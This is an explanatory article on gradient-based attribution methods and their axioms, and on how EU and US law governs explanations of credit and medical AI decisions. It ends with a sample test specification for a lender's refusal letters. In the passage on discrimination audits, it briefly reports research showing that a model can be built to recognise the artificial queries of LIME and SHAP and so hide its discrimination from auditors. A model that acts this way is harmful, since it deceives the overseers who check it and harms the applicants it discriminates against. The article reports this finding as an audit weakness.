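# Robustness and fairness requirements for gradient-based attribution methods in high-stakes AI

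## How gradient-based attributions are computed

Gradient-based attribution methods are used to explain the output of a neural network. They take a trained network and one input, such as a retinal photograph, a sentence or a loan applicant's details, and return a score for each feature of the input. Each score should reflect how much that feature mattered to the output. The list of scores is called an attribution, or usually a saliency map when it is shown as a heatmap over an image. Other explanation techniques produce similar lists, but gradient-based methods calculate the scores from the network's derivatives, which ordinary training software already computes.

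Researchers developed the main methods between 2013 and 2017, mostly on image classifiers. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) say the methods appeal partly because anyone with access to a trained network can obtain its gradients without altering it. They also note a basic difficulty with attribution, which is that a prediction is one number but an attribution has one for each input feature, so infinitely many sets of scores fit the same prediction. Each method below handles this by adding its own assumption, so two methods can give different scores for the same prediction even when both are applied correctly.

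### Classifiers, logits and gradients

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. The input is a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$: pixel intensities, say, or an applicant's income, age and existing debt. For each class $c$ the network computes a raw score $S_c(x)$, the logit, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

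$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_j \exp S_j}$$

Logits of 2 for "will repay" and 0 for "will default" become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

An attribution can explain the logit or the probability, and the two give different scores, so anyone comparing two attributions needs to know which output each one explains. Softmax divides by a sum over every class, so a feature can raise the probability of "will repay" just by lowering the logit of "will default". Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits for this reason when they generated artificial images that maximise the score of a class. The probability's gradient also shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 1, even where the logit is still rising.

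A network's layers turn the input into logits. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds a constant and applies an activation function. The most common activation function in the work described here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones.

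The input gradient is the list of partial derivatives $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$, the rate at which the output $S_c$ changes when feature $i$ changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. Software computes the whole list in one backward pass, applying the chain rule layer by layer from the output back to the input. A ReLU that had a negative input has a slope of 0, so no gradient passes back through it.

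### The vanilla gradient and the saturation problem

The simplest attribution is the gradient itself. Simonyan and colleagues argued for it from linear models. If a class score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the partial derivatives at the image. The score is

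$$A_i = \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

For a colour image, with three numbers per pixel, they kept the largest of the three absolute values. This gave a map with the same height and width as the image, meant to locate the object that the network had named. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, they used the maps and a colour-segmentation step to draw boxes around objects. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network had been trained only on image labels, without object positions.

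Taking the absolute value of a gradient removes its sign. This does little harm in photographs, where the same object can produce gradients of opposite sign depending on whether it is darker or lighter than its background. In a credit decision, the sign is most of what the applicant wants to know, and many implementations keep it.

A very small network shows where the gradient fails. It has one input and one ReLU:

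$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. The output equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 beyond that, because the ReLU's input is negative. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, so the only input gets a score of 0, even though moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

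Saturation occurs when a feature contributes to the output but the gradient with respect to it is zero because the function has flattened out. Suppose x is an applicant's income and f is a credit score that stops rising at an income of 1. For an applicant with an income above 1, the gradient is 0. This correctly indicates that a slightly higher income would not change the score, but it is badly wrong as a measure of whether income got this person the loan.

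### Gradient × Input

A cheap modification multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature:

$$A_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product of the derivative and the input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. Multiplying by the input converts the derivative, which is a rate, into an amount in the same units as the output. For a linear model without a constant term, these amounts are exact and add up to the output.

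In the example, the product is 2 × 0 = 0, so the saturation problem remains. Multiplying by the input also means that a feature whose value is 0 always scores 0. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the case of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, the map can never highlight the ball. They add that a multiplied map may look crisp only because the input image is crisp. The same problem with zero values is harder to see in tables of numbers. If a bank rescales its data so that average income is 0, an applicant with exactly average income scores 0 for income, whatever the gradient.

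### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to deal with saturation. It uses the slopes at all points on a straight line that runs to the input from a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. For images the usual baseline is a black picture; for a credit model it could be an average applicant. With $x'$ for the baseline, the score of feature $i$ is

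$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $f$ is the output to be explained. The integral is the average slope along the line, and the factor in front is the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value. The result is a signed score for each feature.

For the small network with baseline 0 and input 2, the points on the line are 2α. The slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2. The distance from the baseline to the input is 2, so the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1. This equals f(2) − f(0) because Integrated Gradients scores always add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness.

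In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the integral, and they advise developers to check the total and add steps if it is off. The example shows why this check is needed, since 20 steps give 0.9 and 300 steps give 0.993 when we use their formula, which takes the slope at the end of each step, and the common convention that ReLU has slope 0 at 0. A single step uses only the slope at x = 2 and gives 0, the same result as Gradient × Input.

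The choice of baseline can matter more than the number of steps. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider a model that multiplies two features, f = x₁x₂, at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature scores 1/2, but with a baseline of (1, 0), the first scores 0 and the second scores 1. Both results are correct because they describe different comparisons, but a bank could give a rejected applicant different reasons depending on whether it compared her with the average applicant or the average successful one. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that produces an output near zero and carries no signal. The black image they use still has a drawback, because black pixels in the input do not differ from it and so score 0.

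They also applied the method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye complication of diabetes, from photographs of the retina. In their example, the large scores fell on a few visible lesions and were positive at the edges and negative inside. A retina specialist could use this information, though one image is weak evidence about the network in general.

### SmoothGrad

Maps of raw gradients tend to look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over parts of the image that seem irrelevant. To find the cause, Smilkov and colleagues tracked the derivatives at one pixel while changing the whole image by amounts too small for a person to notice. The network classified every altered image correctly, but the derivatives varied widely. They conjecture that the gradient at a single point partly reflects meaningless local fluctuations in the function, and that an average over nearby points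 would be more informative.

SmoothGrad computes such an average. It adds random noise to the input $n$ times, takes the gradient each time and averages the results:

$$\hat{A}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The output has the same form as a gradient map, and the same averaging can be applied to Integrated Gradients and most other methods. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and that using more than 50 samples changed little. They compared methods by eye on 200 random images because there was no correct map to compare against. The comparison therefore shows only that averaging makes the maps look cleaner. Some of the speckle it removes may accurately reflect the network's behavior, as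 they acknowledge.

Sarpong and Commey write the formula as an average of the gradients' absolute values, whereas the original averages the signed gradients. They point out that only the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model.

Smoothing does very little to fix saturation. Suppose inputs in the small example range from 0 to 2. Noise of 20% then has a standard deviation of 0.4, and about 0.6% of noisy copies of x = 2 fall below 1, where the slope is 1. The expected score is therefore about 0.006, and nearly three in four runs with 50 samples would return exactly 0. The method was later used more to make attributions stable.

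### Guided Backpropagation

*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation to show which parts of an image activate a chosen neuron. The same procedure works for a class logit. It alters the backward pass at every ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal where the ReLU's input was negative, and the guided version also blocks it where the returning signal is itself negative. With $z$ for the ReLU's input and $R$ for the signal that arrives from the layer above, the signal passed down is

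$$R_{\text{below}} = R \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R > 0]$$

where each bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The output is a map at the resolution of the image, usually much sharper than a raw gradient map. It is not a true gradient, as the paper itself notes, and Wang and colleagues object that it cannot identify features that count against a class.

In the small network, the ReLU enters the output with a minus sign, so the signal that comes back to it is −1, and the guided rule blocks it. The score is therefore 0 at both x = 2 and x = 0.5, even though the true slope at x = 0.5 is 1. The maps also barely change when someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers, which is a separate reason to distrust them.

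### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM scores regions of an image. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters over a picture; each filter yields a feature map, a coarse grid that records where the filter responded. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer, where they expected the best compromise between meaning and position. First they take the gradient of the class logit $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map $A^k$ and average it over the $Z$ cells of the map, which gives each map one weight. Then they add up the maps with those weights and apply a ReLU:

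$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \Big)$$

Grad-CAM was designed to separate the evidence for one class from the evidence for another. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, its maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" highlighted different animals, while the Guided Backpropagation maps for the two classes were nearly identical. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, however. In the networks originally tested, each map was a grid of 14 × 14 cells, which software then stretches over the image. On a 224 × 224 pixel image, each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels, so the map can fail to distinguish a small lesion from the tissue around it. The final ReLU also removes regions that count against the class.

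The small example has no convolutional layer, but if we treat its single ReLU as a one-cell feature map, the weight is −1, the cell's value is 0, and the result is again 0.

### Costs and the usual alternatives

The table lists how much computation each method requires and which settings the user must choose. Anyone who receives an attribution should ask which settings were used and whether it explains a logit or a probability.

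| Method | Settings | Backward passes | Score at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | Signed or absolute values | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient × Input | Where zero lies on each feature's scale | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | Baseline, number of steps | Usually 20 to 300 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | Noise level, number of samples | One per sample, often 50 | About 0.006 on average |
| Guided Backpropagation | Neuron or class | 1 | 0 |
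| Grad-CAM | Layer | 1 | 0 |

Studies often compare these methods with SHAP and LIME, which need no gradients. SHAP estimates each feature's Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. This value is the average change in the output when that feature joins those already present, over all the orders in which features could join. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input, fits a weighted sum to the outputs, and uses the weights as scores.

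### Scoring the tokens of a language model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a list of numbers called its embedding. The methods differentiate with respect to the embeddings because these can change by any amount, while words cannot. This gives each token one score for every number in its embedding, and the user has to combine these into a single score. Adding them up preserves the total of Integrated Gradients. The user can also take the length of the gradient vector, but this loses the sign.

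Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to text in 2017, using an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. No real token has that embedding, but they argue that the choice is reasonable because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. In a model that sorted questions by the type of answer they need, "how many" scored highly for numerical answers, as expected, but the name "charles" triggered yes/no answers because of an accident in the training data. They also computed attributions for each output token of a translation system and found that German "morgen" drew mostly on English "morning". That system was an LSTM, an older type of network, and needed 100 to 1,000 integration steps per attribution.

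For a model that generates text, the output to explain is the logit or probability of one generated token, and the features are the tokens before it. Explaining a 500-token answer token by token, with 100 steps for each, takes 50,000 backward passes. For transformers, the architecture of current language models, Sarpong and Commey name two other methods as standard: attention rollout, which combines the weights that the model's layers place on earlier tokens, and a version of relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the inputs layer by layer.

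Firm figures on how widely people use attributions in general are hard to find. Sarpong and Commey call feature attribution one of the "dominant interfaces" between complex models and their users, and Integrated Gradients the most widely used method that integrates along a path. Both claims are judgements by people who know the literature well, but their survey did not try to measure its size.

### Five requirements

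Attribution scores differ in practice as well as in the small example. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. A hospital or a bank therefore cannot decide from a method's formula alone whether to act on its scores.

Theoretical soundness means that the scores obey stated mathematical rules, such as giving identical attributions to two networks that compute the same function. Faithfulness is how accurately an attribution represents what the model does with a given input. Stability means that a small change to the input that does not change the prediction should not change the attribution much, even if an attacker chose the change. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) describes stability as crucial for every explanation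 method. Security means that an outsider cannot use the explanations to find out whose records were in the training data, or to copy the model. Fairness means that the explanations are as faithful, stable and simple for one group of people as for another.

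## Deciding what the explanation has to show

A test can only show whether attribution scores are good enough to support a particular statement, such as "the network looked at the tumour" or "we refused you because of missed payments". Scores that are good enough for one statement can be useless for another, so whoever chooses the tests has to write the statement down first.

### Four uses and the claim behind each

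Suppose a network classifies a chest X-ray as pneumonia, and the saliency map highlights part of the lung. The clinician wants to know whether the output depended on diseased tissue or on something irrelevant, such as a hospital's label in the corner of the film. The map is useful for this only if it is faithful, meaning that it shows what the network relied on in that image. A common test compares the map with a radiologist's outline. Sarpong and Commey object that this confuses faithfulness with plausibility, which is how well the map matches what a person would have marked. If the network relied on the label, a map that highlights the diseased lung scores well but misleads the clinician, while a map that highlights the label scores badly even though it reveals the problem.

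A better test is to cover the highlighted tissue and check that the output falls more than it does after covering an equally large area elsewhere. The cover has to look realistic, because a black rectangle inside a lung resembles nothing in the training data and can lower the output by itself. Common attribution maps have often proved inadequate in medical imaging. Even if a map passes, the diagnosis may be wrong, since a network can use the right tissue and still misclassify it.

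A lender's claim is different. Take a model that uses monthly income $i$ and debt $b$, both in thousands of euros, and the number of missed payments $m$. It approves an application when the score is at least 0:

$$f = i - b - 1.5 \min(m, 2)$$

A refused applicant has an income of 3, a debt of 2 and four missed payments, which subtract 3 from her score, so her score is 3 − 2 − 3 = −2. The lender compares her with an approved applicant who has the same income, a debt of 1, no missed payments and a score of 2. With this baseline, Integrated Gradients gives 0 for income, −1 for debt and −3 for missed payments, which add up to the −4 difference between the scores. The lender can truthfully tell her that, compared with that applicant, missed payments lowered her score the most. The raw gradient gives missed payments 0, because the score stops falling after two missed payments.

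The lender therefore claims that certain factors lowered this person's score more than others did, relative to a stated baseline. Its tests need to cover the sign of the attribution scores, the choice of baseline and the order of the largest factors. The order matters most, because a refusal letter usually lists factors without numbers.

The applicant wants to know what to change. Missed payments have the largest score, but with three or even two of them her result would still be −2. If she paid off the whole debt of €2,000, her result would rise to 0 and the model would approve her. The main reason for the refusal is therefore not the most useful factor for her to change. She needs a counterfactual explanation, a statement that a particular change to the input would have reversed the decision. The lender can test it without an attribution by running the model on the changed application.

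The change also has to be possible. Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that an applicant can cancel a credit card but can't become younger. Some changes also cause others. For example, an applicant who repays a debt from savings has less in savings. Sarpong and Commey found published papers that read an attribution as the effect of raising a feature by one unit, an interpretation the scores do not support. Neither the attribution nor the counterfactual can show whether repaying the debt would make her a more reliable borrower, because that is a claim about the world.

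An auditor checking for discrimination usually wants to establish that it is absent across thousands of decisions. A score of 0 for sex proves little if the model never received the applicant's sex but did receive her occupation and postcode. Sarpong and Commey also describe work by Slack and colleagues, who showed that a model can be built to discriminate against real applicants while its LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless. Both methods query the model with artificial records, and a model can be designed to detect these and treat them without discrimination. The auditor therefore has to start by comparing decisions between groups. Attributions may then help trace a difference to particular inputs, although researchers have proved that common methods cannot support some claims.

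In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion from European law. They derived requirements for explanations from several legal fields, including data protection and product liability, and found that each field requires different properties. Explanation methods available at the time did not fully meet these requirements, especially those for correctness and for estimating confidence in an explanation.

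### What the law requires

No rule in the table obliges anyone to use a particular attribution method, and none sets a metric or a minimum score for explanations.

| Rule | Who receives what | Method, metric or threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person concerned: meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | None |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The consumer: a clear and comprehensible explanation of the credit assessment | None |
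| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The organisation using the system: information for interpreting and overseeing it | None for explanations |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | None |
| US Regulation B | The refused applicant: the specific principal reasons | None required; the official commentary describes two acceptable methods |

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" at least in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Lawyers argued for years over whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that it does, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.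 An Austrian operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which failed to explain to her how it had reached the result.

The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. Paragraph 66 of the judgment, which datenschutz notizen quotes, also requires the explanation to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. A company that regards some of the information as a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer sees.

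The words "actually applied" seem to rule out a plausible explanation that does not match the model, so a company that relies on attribution scores should have evidence that the scores are faithful to the model. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. A lender that sends only attribution scores has not provided this counterfactual.

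These rights apply more widely than the word "solely" suggests. As Górski explains, the Court held in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 that an outside agency's credit score can count as the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The right to an explanation in the Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, is broader still and covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of that processing and its effect on the decision.

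European courts have disagreed about how individual an explanation must be. Górski reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court accepted aggregate weights, which describe the model across all cases. That is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's 2025 press release, which refers to how the decision was taken "in respect of him or her". If income carries half the weight across all of a model's decisions but one applicant is refused because of credit history, aggregate weights would give that applicant the wrong reason.

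### The AI Act and its postponement

Most of the duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring. Other systems are high-risk because they belong to regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

Articles 13 and 14 mostly concern the relationship between the provider that supplies a system and the deployer that uses it. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, summarise the duties as instructions for use that cover the system's purpose and limits, guidance on interpreting its outputs and measures for human oversight. A hospital could use this information to train its clinicians. Neither article entitles a patient or a borrower to an explanation.

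Article 86 gives the affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers only Annex III systems, so a patient has no right under it if the diagnostic system is high-risk only because it is a medical device. It also does not apply where other EU law already provides the right. Górski concludes that credit applicants must therefore rely on the Consumer Credit Directive.

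In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed many of the high-risk duties. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices. Articles 13 and 14 are in Section 2, so the delay includes them.

It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. It is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives as the Act's original general application date. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines them, is in a postponed section. A deployer could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027. Until a court or regulator decides,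 it is safer for deployers to prepare for explanation requests now.

### Refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. A lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the minimum score is not enough.

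The official commentary on Regulation B comes closest to naming a method. It describes two acceptable ways to pick reasons from a credit-scoring system. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results. In attribution terms, the two methods differ only in their baseline. A lender using Integrated Gradients could choose either baseline but would still need to show that its reasons are substantially similar to those from one of the two methods. The commentary also warns that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

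The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, published circulars on how the duty applies to complex algorithms. It withdrew them on 12 May 2025 (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*), but the withdrawal left the duty itself in place. In November 2025 the Bureau also proposed changes to the regulation's provisions on discrimination, so lenders should check the wording in force before they design a notice.

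### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues tried to work out which explanation methods suit which article of the AI Act. They assessed ten model-agnostic methods, which work with any kind of model because they need only its inputs and outputs. The ten include SHAP and LIME but no gradient-based methods.

The researchers first translated each article into technical properties. In their reading, an explanation under Article 86 must include the features that influenced the output and leave out those that did not. It must also be stable, short and somewhat resistant to deliberate manipulation. Article 86 mentions none of these properties. They then scored every method from 1 to 5 on each property. ChatGPT produced the initial estimates, and the researchers changed all of them after reviewing the literature.

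The formula combines the scores in two steps. For each group of properties $p$ (faithfulness, robustness, complexity), it takes an average weighted by legal importance, and then it averages the groups:

$$w_p = \frac{\sum_{s} \lambda_s \cdot \text{score}_s}{\sum_{s} \lambda_s}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{p} w_p$$

Here the scores are divided by 5, $n$ is the number of groups the article requires, and $\lambda_s$ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial one. For Article 86, SHAP came first (0.80). Anchors, which explains a prediction with a short if-then rule, came second (0.68).

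The result for Anchors shows a weakness in the formula. Anchors scored 1 out of 5 on stability, which the researchers treat as mandatory, and 3 on resistance to manipulation, so its robustness score is only 0.33. Its 0.70 for faithfulness and perfect 1.00 for brevity still raise the average to 0.68. A lender could not defend reasons that change from one run to the next by pointing out that they are short. Each property that a claim depends on needs its own pass mark, so that a good result on one cannot make up for a failure on another.

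Sovrano and colleagues varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the ranking held. They did not vary the 1-to-5 scores in the same way, although the scores are more subjective than the weights. They also say that the results are not proof of compliance. A team that uses gradient-based attributions can use their list of properties, but it has to measure its own method, because a high score for exact SHAP values is not evidence about Integrated Gradients with a particular baseline.

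### Explanations that comply without helping

Górski makes the more basic objection that technical explanations can become a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally meets its duty of transparency while the applicant learns nothing she can use. A bank might tell her in a letter that her age contributed 40% towards the rejection, but she would still not know why the bank considers age relevant, whether it is allowed to, or what she could do about it.

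Górski proposes justification instead, borrowing a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. The parties to a case expect a judge to give the facts, the legal provisions and an argument that connects them, not a description of the neurons that fired while she was deciding. Górski wants a bank to do the same by explaining why it uses certain data and how the score entered its decision. He doesn't accept "the system decided" as an answer, just as a court can't merely report that an expert witness reached a conclusion.

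His evidence that people struggle with technical explanations comes partly from studies in which researchers showed lawyers text where LIME, SHAP or Grad-CAM had highlighted the passages that mattered to a model. The lawyers were unsure how to interpret the highlighting. Credit applicants may react differently to a plain list of reasons, but they are unlikely to find raw scores easier to use than lawyers did.

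The proposal risks letting a bank write a convincing justification after the decision that has little to do with what its model did. An applicant who then corrects the stated problem may be refused again for the real reason. The bank therefore needs evidence that the factors it cites drove the output, which tested attributions can help provide. It can use them internally to establish the factors, then explain in ordinary language why those factors count and what the applicant can do next.

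### A specification for one credit model

Sarpong and Commey published a reporting checklist in July 2026 that helps to put such a plan in writing. Its ten items, R1 to R10, cover the question, the method and the evidence. They offer it as a proposal and set no pass marks. In their credit example, they report an infidelity of 0.012 but don't say whether that is good enough. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the output change an attribution predicts and the actual change, so its size depends on the output's scale. The checklist has no separate entry for the audience or for the exact sentence the attribution must support.

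The specification below adds these entries for an imaginary lender that uses Integrated Gradients to select reasons for its refusal letters.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Audience | Refused applicants |
| Claim | "Compared with applicants we only just approved, these factors did most to raise your estimated risk." |
| Not claimed | That changing a factor would reverse the decision, that the factor causes default, or that the model treats groups equally |
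| R1: model and output | Neural network, version 3.2; the logit for "will default" minus the logit for "will repay", which the lender compares with its cut-off |
| R2: features and display | Ten factors with signed scores. Income and debt-to-income ratio count as one factor because they move together. The letter names up to four factors that raised the risk and shows no numbers |
| R3: baseline | The 200 recent applicants whom the lender approved by the narrowest margin |
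| R4 and R5: absent features and path | Features take the baseline applicant's values; a straight line from each of the 200 with 50 steps, and then the average of the results |
| R6: guarantees | Completeness, relative to the average output of the 200 |
| R7: approximation | 10,000 gradients per applicant; the lender stores the list of baseline applicants and the integration error |
| R10: known weaknesses | Other factors may be correlated, and points along a line can describe applicants who could not exist |

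Items R8 and R9 concern test results. The pass marks here are examples a lender might choose, and no regulator has approved them.

| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to the difference in output to within 0.01, for every letter |
| Random weights (R8) | The average rank correlation with attributions from 20 networks with random weights is below 0.2 |
| Faithfulness (R9) | Replacing the named factors with baseline values lowers the risk more than replacing equally many random unnamed ones, in 95% of 1,000 refusals |
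| Stability (R9) | Changing all money amounts by up to 1%, with the decision unchanged, leaves the named factors the same in 95% of 1,000 refusals |
| Choice of baseline applicants | A different 200 narrowly approved applicants lead to the same named factors in 95% of 1,000 refusals |
| Groups | Faithfulness and stability reach their marks separately for women and men and for each age band |
| Understanding | At least 80 of 100 test readers can name the factors and know that the letter does not promise approval if they change |
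| Suggested change, if the letter gives one | The same version of the model approves the changed application every time |

The completeness mark is an absolute number because some applicants miss the cut-off by very little. Their output is almost the same as the baseline's, so a percentage of the difference would be meaningless. The test with random weights uses 20 networks because a single comparison could pass or fail by luck. With only ten factors, two unrelated rankings typically have a correlation of about 0.33, positive or negative.

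By setting the marks at 95%, the lender decides how many bad letters it will accept. If it refuses 10,000 people a year and its model only just passes the stability test, about 500 of them could receive reasons that a trivial change in the amounts would have altered. A lender that finds this too many can raise the mark, or have staff review any application whose reasons change under the test. The lender should set the marks before it sees the results, and decide at the same time what to do if the model fails. One option is to replace the network with a model simple enough for staff to read the reasons directly from it.

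## Checking what the axioms guarantee

The imaginary lender's specification names completeness as the guarantee behind its refusal letters. Completeness is one of several axioms researchers use to compare attribution methods. An axiom is a property that follows from a method's formula, so anyone can check it on paper before testing a model. The axioms are good for ruling out methods, but they guarantee less than their names suggest. A method that satisfies all of them can still mislead an applicant about what to change.

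### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they distrusted the experiments available in 2017. If deleting the highlighted pixels hardly lowers the model's output, the attribution may be wrong, the model may behave oddly, or the damaged image may be unlike anything in the training data. The team could think of no experiment that told these causes apart.

Write $A_i$ for the score of feature $i$ when a method explains the output $f$ at the input $x$ with baseline $x'$. Completeness requires

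$$\sum_i A_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

The lender's scores of 0, −1 and −3 satisfy completeness because they add up to −4. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness gives the size and sign of the scores a meaning, since each score is a share of a known total. Completeness does not determine the shares, however, because a method that always assigned the whole −4 to the first feature in the file would also satisfy it.

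Sensitivity requires a feature to have a non-zero score if the input and baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. The gradient violates this axiom in the saturated example from the first section. A companion axiom, dummy, requires a score of 0 for any feature that never affects the output.

Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for two networks that give the same output for every input, even if their weights differ. Training can arrive at either set of weights by chance, and an applicant's reasons should not depend on which one it happened to be. Guided Backpropagation breaks this axiom, as a small network shows:

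$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + x_2$$

The first two terms cancel, so $f$ equals $x_2$ and does not depend on $x_1$. But when $x_1$ is positive, the guided rule passes the signal through the first ReLU and blocks the negative signal at the second, so $x_1$ gets a score of 1. The rule therefore also violates the dummy axiom.

Linearity applies when a model is a weighted sum of other models, for example $f = 0.5 f_1 + 0.5 f_2$. The attribution for $f$ must be the same weighted sum of the attributions for $f_1$ and $f_2$. This is useful for a bank that averages the outputs of several networks, a case that *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (2022) mentions. Symmetry applies when swapping two features never changes the output. If the two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline,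 they must get equal scores.

Input-shift invariance requires that if a bank adds a constant to a feature and adjusts the model to cancel the change, the attributions stay the same, because every decision does.

| Method | Complete-ness | Sensitivity | Dummy | Implementation invariance | Linearity | Symmetry | Input-shift invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient (signed) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
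| Gradient × Input | Special cases | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the baseline shifts too |
| SmoothGrad | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guided Backpropagation | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| SHAP (exact) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the baseline data shift too |

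These entries follow from the methods' formulas. The SmoothGrad row describes the average over unlimited samples, with equally strong noise on every feature. Gradient × Input is complete relative to a baseline of 0 for ReLU networks without constant terms. Grad-CAM scores cells of a hidden layer, so stretching its map to the size of the image can highlight a pixel that the model ignores.

Sarpong and Commey publish a larger table that lacks the last column of this one and differs in some entries. They do not list the gradient as satisfying symmetry, although a function that is symmetric in two features has equal slopes in those features wherever their values are equal. They also list Grad-CAM as satisfying linearity, but its final ReLU breaks linearity, as does taking the absolute value of a gradient.

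### How Integrated Gradients satisfies them

Before 2017, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation already dealt with saturation by replacing gradients with the effect of a full step from a baseline and passing the result back through the layers. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the chain rule does not hold in general for such steps, so the scores can depend on how the network is implemented. Gradients obey the chain rule but saturate. The researchers proposed Integrated Gradients to try to handle saturation without making the scores depend on the implementation.

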